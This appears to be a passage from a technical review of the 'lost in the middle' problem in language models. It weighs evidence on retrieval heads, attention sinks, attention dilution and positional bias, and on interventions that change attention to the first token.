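Retrieval heads also matter for more realistic tasks. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about recent news articles and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones. The score was about 56 with all heads intact or with random heads removed, but it fell to 47.5 when they removed 50 retrieval heads and to 32.3 when they removed 100. On school maths problems that the model solved step by step, removing 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45% to 2%. Removing 100 random heads also cut it to 21%, so part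 of the loss comes from general damage to the model.

Later studies have widened the definition. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copying score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it. It instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from the question to the relevant text. *DySCO* (2026) adopts this method because the selected heads work well across many subjects and tasks, while *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the copying score.

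The active heads also change from one output token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 copied at some point. Disabling the heads that were active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same number from a fixed list of top retrieval heads. When the team disabled active heads, some heads from the fixed list took over, but disabling 20 still cut accuracy from 100% to zero. An experiment that disables one fixed set of heads could therefore underestimate how much a model depends on retrieval.

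### Missing and competing matches

Copying fails if the head finds no match, as when an induction head needs an exact repeat but the question uses "Benjamin" and the text uses "Ben". A retrieval head may still succeed if earlier layers have given the two names similar representations. A missing match would cause a dip in accuracy in the middle of the prompt only if the model built those representations less well there.

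The head can also find too many matches. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the model became worse at predicting "Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" again.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how strongly distracting text competes for attention with the passage containing the answer in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the answer passage's attention score before softmax was 7 to 10 points higher than that of repetitive filler, but only 2 to 3 points higher than that of passages on the same subject without the answer. Because softmax is exponential, one token from a related passage receives about as much attention as 340 filler tokens. If related passages make up 10% of the distracting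 text and filler makes up the rest, the related passages receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distracting text.

Accuracy followed a similar pattern. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of related passages caused much of the drop in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, they accounted for 58% of the total drop between prompts with no related passages and prompts full of them.

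Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared how neutral text and similar, competing sentences affect retrieval in five models of up to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" at a random position and ended by asking for the code. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly 96% to 100% of the time when the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler was similar sentences about secret codes.

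Most of this loss came from sentences that gave the river a different code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the models' accuracy was at least 97% without such a conflict and 25% to 52% with one or more. But a prompt with two codes for the river has no single right answer, so these errors are not all failures of retrieval. With neutral filler, accuracy averaged at least 96% over random depths, which rules out a large dip in the middle. For this model and task, a long prompt alone did not cause information to be lost from the middle.

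In the same tests, the weight on the correct sentence predicted the model's loss much better than length did. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, a measure based on this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the weight fell to about 0.35 and then rose steeply. Liu did not change the weights directly, so the results do not prove that low weight caused the errors.

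### Dilution, with and without a sink

Attention dilution can weaken a match even without a strong rival. Suppose that the matching token scores 10, the sink at the first token scores 9 and n other tokens score 0. With the sink, the match gets a weight of

exp(10) / (exp(10) + exp(9) + n)

because each of the other tokens adds exp(0), or 1, to the total.

| Other tokens (n) | Weight of match, with sink | Weight of match, without sink | Weight of sink |
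|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

In the short prompt, the sink reduces the match's share of the head's attention by 25 percentage points. In the longest prompt, it reduces that share by only about 1 point, because the 100,000 other tokens receive most of the attention with or without a sink. Dilution therefore reduces the match's share more than the sink does in very long prompts. A single rival token with a score of 10 would receive as much attention as about 22,000 of the other tokens.

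As in the earlier examples, the sink scales down all content equally, here by 26% with 1,000 other tokens, so it cannot weaken the middle more than other positions. Dilution also affects every position equally when the question comes last, because the head then divides its attention among the same tokens wherever the fact is.

The example keeps the sink's score fixed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* considers a sink that always takes half of the attention and argues that it does more harm in longer prompts. For the sink to keep that share, its score would have to rise with length. The match's weight would then fall from 0.96 to 0.48 in the short prompt and from 0.18 to 0.09 in the longest. The weight halves in both, but the loss could matter more in a long prompt if it pushed the weight below the level the model needs. The finding that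 sink rates tend to fall in longer texts is some evidence against a fixed share.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove how much better a match has to be as a prompt grows. To guarantee a weight of w against n other tokens, the match has to outscore each of them by at least

ln(n) + ln(w / (1 − w))

To get half of the attention, the match needs a lead of 6.9 points with 1,000 other tokens and 11.5 with 100,000. In the example without a sink, it would need a score of 14.6 instead of 10 to keep its weight of 0.96 in the longest prompt. Gao and colleagues measured leads of 7 to 10 points over filler, which is in the range where the number of other tokens matters. Those leads are averages over whole passages, though, and the best token in a passage may have a larger one.

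Bansal and colleagues also tested models on finding a bug in increasingly long code. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell sharply as the code grew, and letting the model reason before answering helped much less with long code than with short. They prove that a token generated during reasoning can carry only as much of a fact as its attention weight on that fact allows. This is compatible with the earlier finding that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length, because if one generated token retrieves the fact, later tokens can copy it from nearby.

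The team's remedy is good evidence that some facts are present in a model's representations but not retrieved. They kept the keys and values of the whole prompt fixed and briefly trained only the part of the model that makes queries, using passages from the same prompt. The new queries could only retrieve what those keys and values already contained, yet this training raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on parts of two long-context benchmarks. The tests did not compare positions, so they do not show whether retrieval improved most for facts in the middle.

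Other researchers change softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of length, so that a good match's lead grows too. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens zero weight.

Sharpening attention in a model that is already trained is less promising. When Gao and colleagues divided the attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9, which widens the gaps between them, accuracy fell regardless of the share of related passages. This isn't strong evidence against dilution, because the change also disrupted a model that had learned to work with the original scores.

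Another of their results is harder to explain with attention weights alone. They shortened prompts of 131,000 tokens by removing either related passages or random Wikipedia passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, both methods improved accuracy about equally, although related passages should take far more attention. Random passages may take more attention than the repetitive filler for which the team measured scores. If they don't, length must reduce accuracy in some way that this simple calculation leaves out.

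### Distance from the question

Positional encoding can make a match's score depend on where the match is in the prompt. The match in the example might score 10 near the end but only 8 in the middle.

| Other tokens | Sink | Weight near the end | Weight in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | no | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | yes | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | no | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | yes | 0.17 | 0.03 |

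With 1,000 other tokens, the sink more than doubles the gap between the two positions, from 0.21 to 0.46. This case is the most favorable to the two-part explanation, because the sink turns a moderate weakness in the middle into a severe one. With 100,000 other tokens, the sink barely changes the gap.

But a score that falls steadily with distance would be lowest at the start of the prompt, not in the middle. If it fell by another 2 points between the middle and the start, a fact at the start would get a weight of 0.04 in the short prompt with the sink. Positional decay alone therefore produces a recency bias, and a U-shaped curve needs something else that favors the start.

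Liu's experiments are also evidence against a simple effect of distance. In one condition, the model could not attend to the filler, but every other token kept its original position. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to about 50% in this condition, compared with 96% to 99% when the filler was visible and the distances were the same. Liu suggests that the gaps in position lowered accuracy because the model had never seen such gaps in training. Distance itself barely reduced this small model's accuracy on an easy lookup task, but it might matter more when the match is weaker.

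### When a retrieval head attends to the sink

The most direct link between sinks and failed copying comes from Wu and colleagues, who describe three kinds of error in the hidden-sentence test. In incomplete retrieval, the model leaves out part of the sentence, such as the sandwich. In wrong extraction, the retrieval heads attend to the wrong part of the text. In hallucination, the model invents an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, and its retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token of the prompt.

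This pattern has two possible explanations. The sink might take attention from a match the head could have used, or the head might have found no match and attended to the sink because it had nothing to retrieve. The two can look much the same in an attention plot. With 1,000 other tokens, the sink gets a weight of 0.67 if the match scores 8 and 0.89 if the match scores 0.

Removing the sink would distinguish a weak match from a missing one. Attention to the weak match would rise from 0.25 to 0.75, but the missing match would still get only about 0.001. Wu and colleagues did not run this test. They illustrate the pattern with an example and do not report how often it occurs or whether it is more common when the sentence is in the middle. Their finding connects the two mechanisms, but it does not show that the sink causes the error or that either mechanism produces the dip.

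### What the two-part explanation predicts

Some sources already treat the cause as settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents lost in the middle as a direct result of attention dilution and positional bias. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), positional bias and sinks together draw attention away from content, an effect it calls "attention dilution". It reports that a model given standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the prompt. Because this figure is a total for all the content, it does not show that the middle gets less than its share.

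The two-part account can explain the dip only if each step in a chain holds, and researchers can test each step by placing the same fact at different positions in a prompt.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model stores the fact equally well at every position | Researchers can read the fact from the passage's representations wherever it is | They can read it at the ends but not in the middle |
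| Heads that retrieve the fact score it lower in the middle | Scores before softmax dip in the middle | Scores stay level or fall steadily towards the start |
| In those same heads, the sink takes weight that the fact needs | The sink's weight during the answer is large, and largest for facts in the middle | The sink's weight is small, or the same at every position |
| The sink makes the loss in the middle worse | Lowering its score in those heads helps most in the middle | Accuracy does not change, or changes equally everywhere |
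| The model relies on those heads at the ends | Disabling them hurts most at the ends and flattens the curve | Disabling them hurts most in the middle |

If induction or retrieval heads already fail in the middle of a prompt, disabling them should reduce accuracy there only slightly. Accuracy should fall more at the ends, where the heads still work, and approach the accuracy in the middle. If accuracy instead fell more in the middle, that would mean the heads had been helping the model recover facts from there.

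Neither sinks nor the basic copying circuit accounts for the second step, a lower score in the middle of the prompt, so the explanation still needs a cause that depends on position. One candidate is the combination of positional encoding, which can favor recent tokens, and the causal mask, which can favor early ones.

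## Measurements of attention by position

If copying heads fail in the middle of a prompt, a fact there should receive less attention than the same fact at either end. Researchers can check this by recording a model's attention weights as it answers with the fact in different positions. Most who have done so found that attention, like accuracy, is U-shaped with respect to the fact's position. It is less clear what causes the U in attention, or how much of the U in accuracy it explains.

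### Attention to each passage

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, made the first close measurement of attention by position. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, Liu and colleagues' twenty-passage test, with the answer in the tenth passage, and studied the questions it got wrong. They averaged the attention weights from the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, over each passage's tokens and over all layers and heads.

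Passages near the start and end got more attention than those in the middle. This U shape remained after the team shuffled the passages, so it was not due only to the test listing distractors in decreasing order of relevance. The tenth passage got more attention when it held the answer, so relevance also affected attention. In 74% of the 712 wrong answers, the passage closest in wording to the model's answer was among the ten with the most attention, compared with 50% expected by chance.

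The team then modelled attention as a sum:

attention to a passage = relevance + position bias + noise

If the attention a passage receives is the sum of its relevance and a bias for its position, two passages should rank the same way by attention at any position, and two positions should rank the same way for any passage. On 100 questions, the first prediction held in 72% of comparisons and the second in 83%, where chance would give 50%. A version that multiplies relevance and bias fitted about equally well.

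To estimate the bias, the team put the same dummy passage at each position and measured the attention it received. They then subtracted this from the attention the real passage received at that position. With the answer in the middle of twenty passages, ranking by raw attention put the right passage in the top three only 21% of the time, little better than the 15% expected by chance. Subtracting the bias raised this to 68%. The attention weights therefore did distinguish the relevant passage in the middle, but the bias hid the difference.

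Finally, while the model answered, they redistributed attention among the passages according to the corrected relevance in the last 16 of 32 layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change, with twenty passages. SynthWiki consists of invented articles about fictional people, so a model can't know the answers from training.

| Model and questions | Answer first | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
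|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu-2-7B, Natural Questions | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, SynthWiki | 53.7 → 57.8 | 43.6 → 51.2 | 60.2 → 68.8 |
| Tulu-2-7B, SynthWiki | 80.4 → 82.2 | 60.3 → 75.2 | 95.8 → 96.1 |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points, which is good evidence that attention among passages affects the answer. But accuracy still dipped there in three of the four cases, and Tulu's accuracy on Natural Questions rose most at the end.

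Hsieh and colleagues kept the total attention on the passages fixed, so the first token's share in each head did not change. The extra attention for middle passages came from other passages. Much of the loss in the middle could therefore be reversed without changing the sink. A sink might still have contributed to the bias in earlier layers, and they leave the root cause open.

### The attention basin

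In *Attention Basin*, Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the attention from the question's tokens to each passage in ten open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. They found the U shape in all ten and named it the attention basin.

They then removed the punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]" from a prompt of twenty shuffled passages, and the U-shaped pattern disappeared. They think the models treat the passages as a list of separate items and favour its beginning and end.

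This result is some evidence against the sink as the cause. Gu and colleagues found sinks in 91% of Llama-3-8B's heads even on random tokens, so stripping the punctuation should leave the sink at the first token intact. If the sink did remain, it does not produce the U alone. But Yi and colleagues report neither the sink's weight nor the accuracy by position for the prompts without punctuation. Punctuation marks might also act as small sinks, and removing them would then change the attention to passages for reasons unrelated to the list.

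The team also argues that position bias arises in the shallow layers, those nearest the input. They split attention into a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content, and propose that position dominates up to some layer, after which content does. As evidence, they report that when they used the attention in different layers to decide where to put the most important of five passages, the shallowest layers gave the best accuracy.

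The effect is hard to attribute to sinks this early in the model. Xu found none in the first two layers of three other models, although Llama-3.1-8B has some there because of its start token. The accompanying proofs assume a U-shaped position term and derive its consequences, so they do not show what causes the U. Explaining that requires a theory of the architecture itself.

Yi and colleagues used these findings to build AttnRank, which measures a model's attention profile in the shallowest layer and then puts the most relevant passages where attention is highest. About 400 prompts are enough to measure the profile. The table compares AttnRank with simpler ways of ordering five passages, on two sets of questions that need facts from more than one passage. Accuracy is the average percentage across ten models, and attention is the average across nine.

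| Order of passages | Attention to correct passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0222 | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| Most relevant first | 0.0222 | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Most relevant last | 0.0234 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 0.0222 | 42.9 | 32.1 |
| AttnRank | 0.0236 | 44.7 | 34.7 |

Putting the best passages at both ends didn't raise the attention they got, as it should have if attention were high there. Accuracy hardly improved on one set and fell slightly on the other. Most of the benefit came from putting the best passages last, which looks more like a recency effect than a basin. Position mattered far less than content in these short prompts. Correct passages got about four times as much attention as wrong ones in every order, while the choice of order changed their attention by about 6%.

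In another test, the team put two relevant passages and one irrelevant passage in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher in the orders where the relevant passages got the most attention. Reordering changed the passages' positions as well as the attention they got, so this correlation cannot show that attention caused the higher accuracy.

### A position signal in the representations

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, looked for the source of position bias inside the model. They gave Mistral-7B lists of 50 key-value pairs and recorded the attention from the last token to each pair. In shallow layers, most attention went to the start or end of the list, wherever the target pair was. From about layer 15, attention followed the target, but more weakly when the target was in the middle, and this effect was stronger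 in longer lists.

The next experiment tested whether the causal mask contributes. The mask lets later tokens attend to more of the prompt than earlier ones, so the representations carry some information about position. In layers 2 to 8, Yu and colleagues let the target pair attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt. This should make a middle pair's representation more like that of the first pair.

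They measured the effect in layers 15 to 20, where they had changed nothing. Attention to the target rose at every position, and in the middle it almost reached the level at the start. Accuracy also improved. Editing the positional encoding was less effective. Giving the target the last pair's position numbers helped somewhat, but giving it the first pair's hurt when the target was near the end.

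As in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, attention to the middle recovered while the first token stayed available as a sink. However, the change also kept the other pairs from mixing into the target's representation, so part of the gain could come from the model storing the fact more cleanly.

A more targeted test avoids that problem. The team averaged Mistral's representations over 2,000 random texts and searched for channels, the individual numbers in a representation, that rise or fall steadily with position. They then lowered one such channel, channel 213, by 0.3 in the tokens of the 26th pair, which the question asked about. Attention to that pair rose above the level of the first pair. The same change to the 36th pair, which the question did not ask about, also raised attention to it above that level. A single position signal can therefore increase attention to a pair whether or not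 the pair is relevant.

This signal comes mainly from the attention mask. Changing which tokens could attend to which shifted the channel a lot, while changing their position numbers hardly affected it. A steadily rising signal would favour only one end of the prompt on its own, but it could produce a U-shaped attention curve when combined with a positional encoding that favours recent tokens, as suggested above.

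Yu and colleagues then multiplied one such channel in the middle layers by a factor below 1, often zero or negative, only when computing the last token's attention. The table shows four models' accuracy before and after this change on lists of 140 pairs, by the target's position in the list.

| Model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 98.6 → 97.6 | 67.0 → 95.8 | 62.4 → 97.6 | 83.4 → 96.8 | 100.0 → 99.6 |
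| Qwen1.5-7B | 100.0 → 97.2 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 84.6 → 98.8 | 60.0 → 76.6 | 56.4 → 94.4 |
| MPT-30B | 71.4 → 99.0 | 34.8 → 65.8 | 31.6 → 48.6 | 41.6 → 46.6 | 74.0 → 69.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.2 → 41.2 | 39.0 → 17.0 | 70.4 → 49.6 | 84.4 → 76.8 | 86.8 → 84.8 |

Gemma is the clearest case, because the change nearly removed a deep dip in accuracy and barely lowered accuracy at the ends. Since only the last token's attention changed, Gemma must already have stored the facts from the middle of the prompt well enough to retrieve them. In Llama-2-13B, the same method lowered accuracy at every position. The team chose the channel and the factor using 100 examples of the same task, which probably inflates the results. On Natural Questions, the average over five positions rose in all eight models, by 1.4 to 9.3 points. Scores changed little on a benchmark of 16 more varied long-text tasks.

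### Correcting the bias before sorting

*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether correcting attention for position bias once is enough to find the right passage, as it should be if position bias is the only reason raw attention differs from relevance. An automated research system designed and ran the experiments and wrote the paper, which the human authors reviewed.

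Attention sorting is an older method for models that use the end of a prompt best. It measures how much attention each passage gets as the model begins its answer, moves the most attended passages to the end, and repeats the process, typically five times. Tang and colleagues suspected that the repeats were necessary only because position bias distorts the first measurement. To estimate the bias in each prompt, they set aside the few passages with the most attention, because they might be relevant, and fitted a curve to the rest. They then subtracted this curve from the attention scores, or divided the scores by it, and sorted once.

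The prompts held about 166 SynthWiki passages, or 28,000 tokens, with the answer at a random position. Each accuracy figure comes from 600 questions.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort by raw attention | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort by corrected attention | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts by raw attention | 95.5 | 70.7 |

In the first model, the correction made no difference because a single ordinary sort already moved the answer passage almost to the end, at position 165 on average. In the second, which has a severe recency bias, the correction gained 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap to five sorts. The team tuned and evaluated the correction on the same questions, so its real benefit may be smaller.

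Tang and colleagues suggest that repeated sorting does more than remove bias, though they did not measure what else it does. Perhaps a distant answer passage gets so little attention that it barely stands out from the distractors. Subtracting a bias curve cannot restore a difference too small to distinguish from noise, but moving the passage closer and measuring again might enlarge it. If so, position would affect how strongly attention responds to relevance, contrary to Hsieh and colleagues' model, which simply adds the effects of position and relevance.

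Their own results are mixed on this point. For Tulu on SynthWiki with twenty passages, attention sorting averaged 94.2% over three positions and their calibration averaged 84.5%, but on Natural Questions calibration scored higher, at 53.9% to 44.6%. Neither comparison gives a separate result for the middle, and Tang and colleagues do not report accuracy by position for their experiment.

### Whether the U includes the first token

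A sink could create the left arm of a U-shaped attention curve because the first passage contains the first token. Suppose a prompt has twenty passages of 150 tokens each, the first token gets 0.6 of the attention, and the other tokens share the rest equally. The average weight per token would be about 30 times as high in the first passage as in any other, even though the rest of that passage's tokens get no more attention than tokens elsewhere.

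This artefact does not explain the results of the three main studies. Hsieh and colleagues put the question before the passages, Yi and colleagues put an instruction there, and Yu and colleagues began with a short label. The sink's own weight therefore falls outside the first item, and the left arm of the curve must come from attention to other tokens. A sink scales those weights down equally within a head, so it would not make a flat profile uneven. Changing the attention to the first token tests that token's role more directly.

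### What an average over heads can hide

Copying heads are too few to dominate an average over all heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) classified between 4% and 9% of the heads in four models as retrieval heads, including 47 of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. If attention to a passage, averaged over all heads, falls by 0.02 when the passage moves to the middle, those 47 heads might each have lost about 0.4, which could ruin retrieval, or the other 977 might each have lost 0.02, perhaps with no effect on the answer.

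Induction heads are even easier to miss on ordinary text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic induction route accounts for under 2% of attention on prose. Average attention could therefore be level or U-shaped across positions regardless of whether the induction heads worked.

Averaging over a selected group of heads is more informative, but the result depends on which heads are selected. In *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), using attention from about ten heads ranked passages best, and adding more heads made the ranking worse. None of the eight best heads for ranking in Llama-3.1-8B was among the top eight by the hidden-sentence test. Bayram found that two ways of detecting retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B had only 22% of the heads in common. Lin and colleagues showed that the active heads also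 change from one output token to the next, so a measurement at the first token of the answer can miss heads that copy the rest.

### Attention weight and influence on the answer

Even in a single head, a high attention weight does not always mean a large influence. A sink with a tiny value vector, for example, receives a high weight but adds little to the head's output. Distant function words, such as "the" and "of", may also have little influence despite the attention they receive. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that they carry nothing that the current token uses.

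The last token can also get the answer without attending to the passage that contains it, if the question's tokens have already gathered the answer in an earlier layer. Hsieh and Yu and their colleagues measured attention from the last token, so their measurements would miss that earlier step.

Tests of whether attention weights show which text influences an answer have had mixed results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites earlier work in which attention-based methods identified the text behind an answer accurately for some models and very inaccurately for others. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), removing the text that an attention-based method had identified greatly changed the probability of the original answer in both Vicuna and Llama-3-8B. When Yu and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the 25th of 50 pairs, accuracy on that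 pair rose. Attention to the right text can clearly affect the answer, but a weight alone does not show how large the effect is.

A U-shaped average of attention by position does not establish that either an attention sink or a failed induction head causes models to lose information from the middle of a prompt. The average that Hsieh and colleagues found also includes attention to passages without the answer, and low attention to those passages is not a failure to copy. To test whether copying fails, researchers have to track the heads that copy and compare their attention to the same target at different depths.

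### Copying heads by depth of the target

No published study appears to report induction scores by the depth of the target in a prompt of fixed length. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) comes close by counting the active induction heads in sequences of different lengths. It found that ordinary models copied a repeated random sequence less well as the distance to the first copy grew. But as with the induction score, every match at each length is equally far back, so the results show the effect of length, not position.

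Studies of retrieval heads often vary depth but then average over it, as Wu and colleagues did. Bayram used five depths but defined retrieval heads by their mean score. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) also averaged its retrieval scores over depths, in texts of at most 512 tokens.

Yu and colleagues provide the one partial exception in an appendix, where they plotted the heads of layer 15 in Mistral-7B separately for each position of the target. Only some heads followed the target, and these gave it clearly less attention in the middle of the list than at the ends. This is the best available evidence that copying heads themselves attend less to the middle, though it comes from one layer of one model and a list of 50 pairs. The team identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test whether they were induction heads.

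The plots also show weights after softmax, so the dip could mean that the target scored lower in the middle or that other tokens, including the first, scored higher. Recording the scores before softmax in the same heads would distinguish between these explanations.

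## Experiments that change attention to the first token

If attention to the first token reduces attention to facts in the middle of a prompt, changing the first token's share should affect accuracy more in the middle than at the ends. Many models break when the token is deleted, so researchers have instead scaled attention to it up or down in trained models, or fine-tuned a model in a way meant to weaken the sink. Of the three main studies, only one reports accuracy by position.

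### Initial saliency

*Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias* (Qiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the first token helps produce the left arm of the U-shaped attention curve. While the model processes a prompt, every token in a passage gives some of its attention to the first token. Qiang and colleagues claim that passage tokens that give more attention to the first token receive more attention when the model predicts the answer. They call this initial saliency.

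The researchers tested the claim in three models with 7 billion parameters, using 200 questions with ten passages each. In one condition, they weakened the attention that tokens in the first two passages gave to the first token of the prompt. In another, they strengthened this attention for tokens in the fifth and sixth passages, and in a third they did both. They then took the 30% of prompt tokens that received the most attention as the model began its answer, and counted how many were in each passage. Weakening a passage's attention to the first token lowered the passage's share of these top tokens, and strengthening it raised the share.

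Because the team changed the weights directly, their result is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be. The reason for the effect is less clear. Qiang and colleagues suggest that a token which attends to the sink picks up some of the sink's tendency to attract attention. The token's representation might become slightly more like the first token's, and its key might then match more queries. They describe their analysis as incomplete. The idea fits one of Yu and colleagues' results, in which attention to a key-value pair in the middle rose after they let that pair attend only to itself and the first token.

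For initial saliency to favour the start of a prompt, early tokens also have to attend to the first token more than late ones do. Qiang and colleagues argue that they must, because an early token has fewer others to share its attention with. Their derivation has an inequality the wrong way round, however. If every visible token gets a weight of at least ε, the nth token can give the first token at most

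1 − (n − 1)ε

The formula gives an upper bound on the first token's share of attention, which falls with n, but the paper treats it as a lower bound. With ε = 0.0001, the upper bound is still 0.8 at the 2,000th token, so a head could give the first token half of its attention throughout the prompt without reaching it. It is plausible that the share falls as n grows, since dilution can shrink it too, but the formula doesn't prove this.

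The team then extends the model in which Hsieh and colleagues added relevance and position bias, by splitting the bias in two:

position bias = effect of positional encoding + initial saliency

The effect of positional encoding rises towards the end of the prompt, and initial saliency falls with distance from the start. Together they make a U only if each effect is steep where it is strongest and levels off towards the middle. If both were straight lines, their sum would be a straight line too. Qiang and colleagues did not measure the two shapes separately.

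### Scaling by passage

Based on this claim, their remedy changes how much each part of the prompt attends to the first token. In each layer they adjust, they find the passages that contain more than their share of the most-attended tokens and multiply those passages' attention to the first token by a factor below 1. They multiply the rest of the prompt's attention to that token by a factor above 1. Adjusting only the middle layers worked best.

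The table shows percentage accuracy on Liu and colleagues' twenty-passage test before and after this change. The last column is the average accuracy at the two end positions minus the average at the three positions between them.

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Average | Ends minus middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.6 → 41.7 | 28.5 → 33.0 | 31.9 → 35.1 | 32.1 → 35.8 | 40.2 → 44.1 | 34.3 → 37.9 | 8.6 → 8.3 |
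| Vicuna-7B | 61.8 → 60.7 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 44.1 → 46.6 | 44.5 → 45.9 | 51.8 → 51.9 | 50.6 → 51.4 | 10.3 → 8.1 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 45.9 → 45.0 | 30.4 → 32.5 | 30.1 → 32.1 | 32.4 → 32.7 | 46.0 → 47.0 | 37.0 → 37.9 | 15.0 → 13.6 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 73.2 → 73.0 | 56.9 → 58.5 | 56.2 → 58.2 | 56.0 → 55.4 | 58.8 → 58.2 | 60.2 → 60.7 | 9.6 → 8.2 |

Llama-2-7B gained the most, 3.6 points on average, but it gained almost as much at the ends (3.5 points) as in the middle (3.8), so the dip is almost as deep as before. The other three models gained 1 to 2 points in the middle and changed very little at the ends, so their curves flattened somewhat. Even in Vicuna, whose curve flattened most, about four fifths of the dip remains. Some of these changes may be noise. With 2,655 questions, the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 2 points, although the margin on a change is narrower because the same questions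 were used before and after.

On the lookup task, here with 50 keys, the method shifts accuracy between positions more clearly.

| Model | 1st key | 15th | 30th | 40th | 50th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.6 → 71.6 | 44.2 → 40.4 | 20.0 → 25.6 | 43.8 → 46.8 | 23.8 → 35.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.6 → 90.0 | 28.8 → 29.4 | 10.0 → 13.8 | 37.8 → 39.4 | 64.2 → 63.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 99.6 → 96.4 | 59.0 → 59.4 | 38.4 → 47.6 | 60.2 → 61.2 | 32.0 → 32.8 |
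| Qwen1.5-7B | 99.4 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 98.2 → 99.4 | 98.8 → 99.4 | 99.0 → 98.6 |

Llama-2-7B lost 8 points at the first key and gained 5.6 at the 30th, but its largest gain, 11.2 points, came at the last key. Tulu lost 3.2 points at the first key and gained 9.2 at the 30th. These changes partly flatten the dip, and they are the best evidence that attention to the first token has some connection with it. The three models with room to improve still score at least 46 points higher at the first key than at the 30th. Qwen1.5-7B, the newest of the four, had almost no dip to remove.

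All four models date from 2023 or early 2024, and the lookup prompts average about 2,000 tokens. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a current model or a much longer prompt.

### More attention to the sink, not less

Qiang and colleagues' method improves recall of facts in the middle of a prompt by making the tokens around those facts attend more to the first token. This fits poorly with the two-part explanation, because if sinks hurt recall by taking attention away from content, the obvious remedy is to weaken them.

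The two ideas could both be true, since a sink might help while the model processes the passages and interfere when it retrieves the answer. But the experiment supports only the helpful role, which is inconsistent with an account in which sinks do nothing except use up attention.

The method also differs from ordinary attention because the team did not rescale the weights to add up to one. Suppose a token in a middle passage gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to content. Multiplying the first weight by 1.5 raises it to 0.9 and leaves the content weight at 0.4, for a total of 1.3. The token then takes in more of the first token's value and just as much content as before. With rescaling, the weights would be 0.69 and 0.31, and the token would take in less content.

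Qiang and colleagues also tried rescaling, and Llama's score fell from 34.3 to 25.4. When they instead kept total attention at one by adjusting the attention to selected key tokens, the score was 31.1. So in the version that works, changing attention to the first token doesn't change attention to the content, at least in the layers the team adjusted. We therefore can't learn much from it about what happens when the total is fixed. The result also counts against one explanation of the gain, that a stronger sink protects middle passages by reducing how much information from other text is mixed into them. Rescaling would reduce this mixing more, but it produced a lower score.

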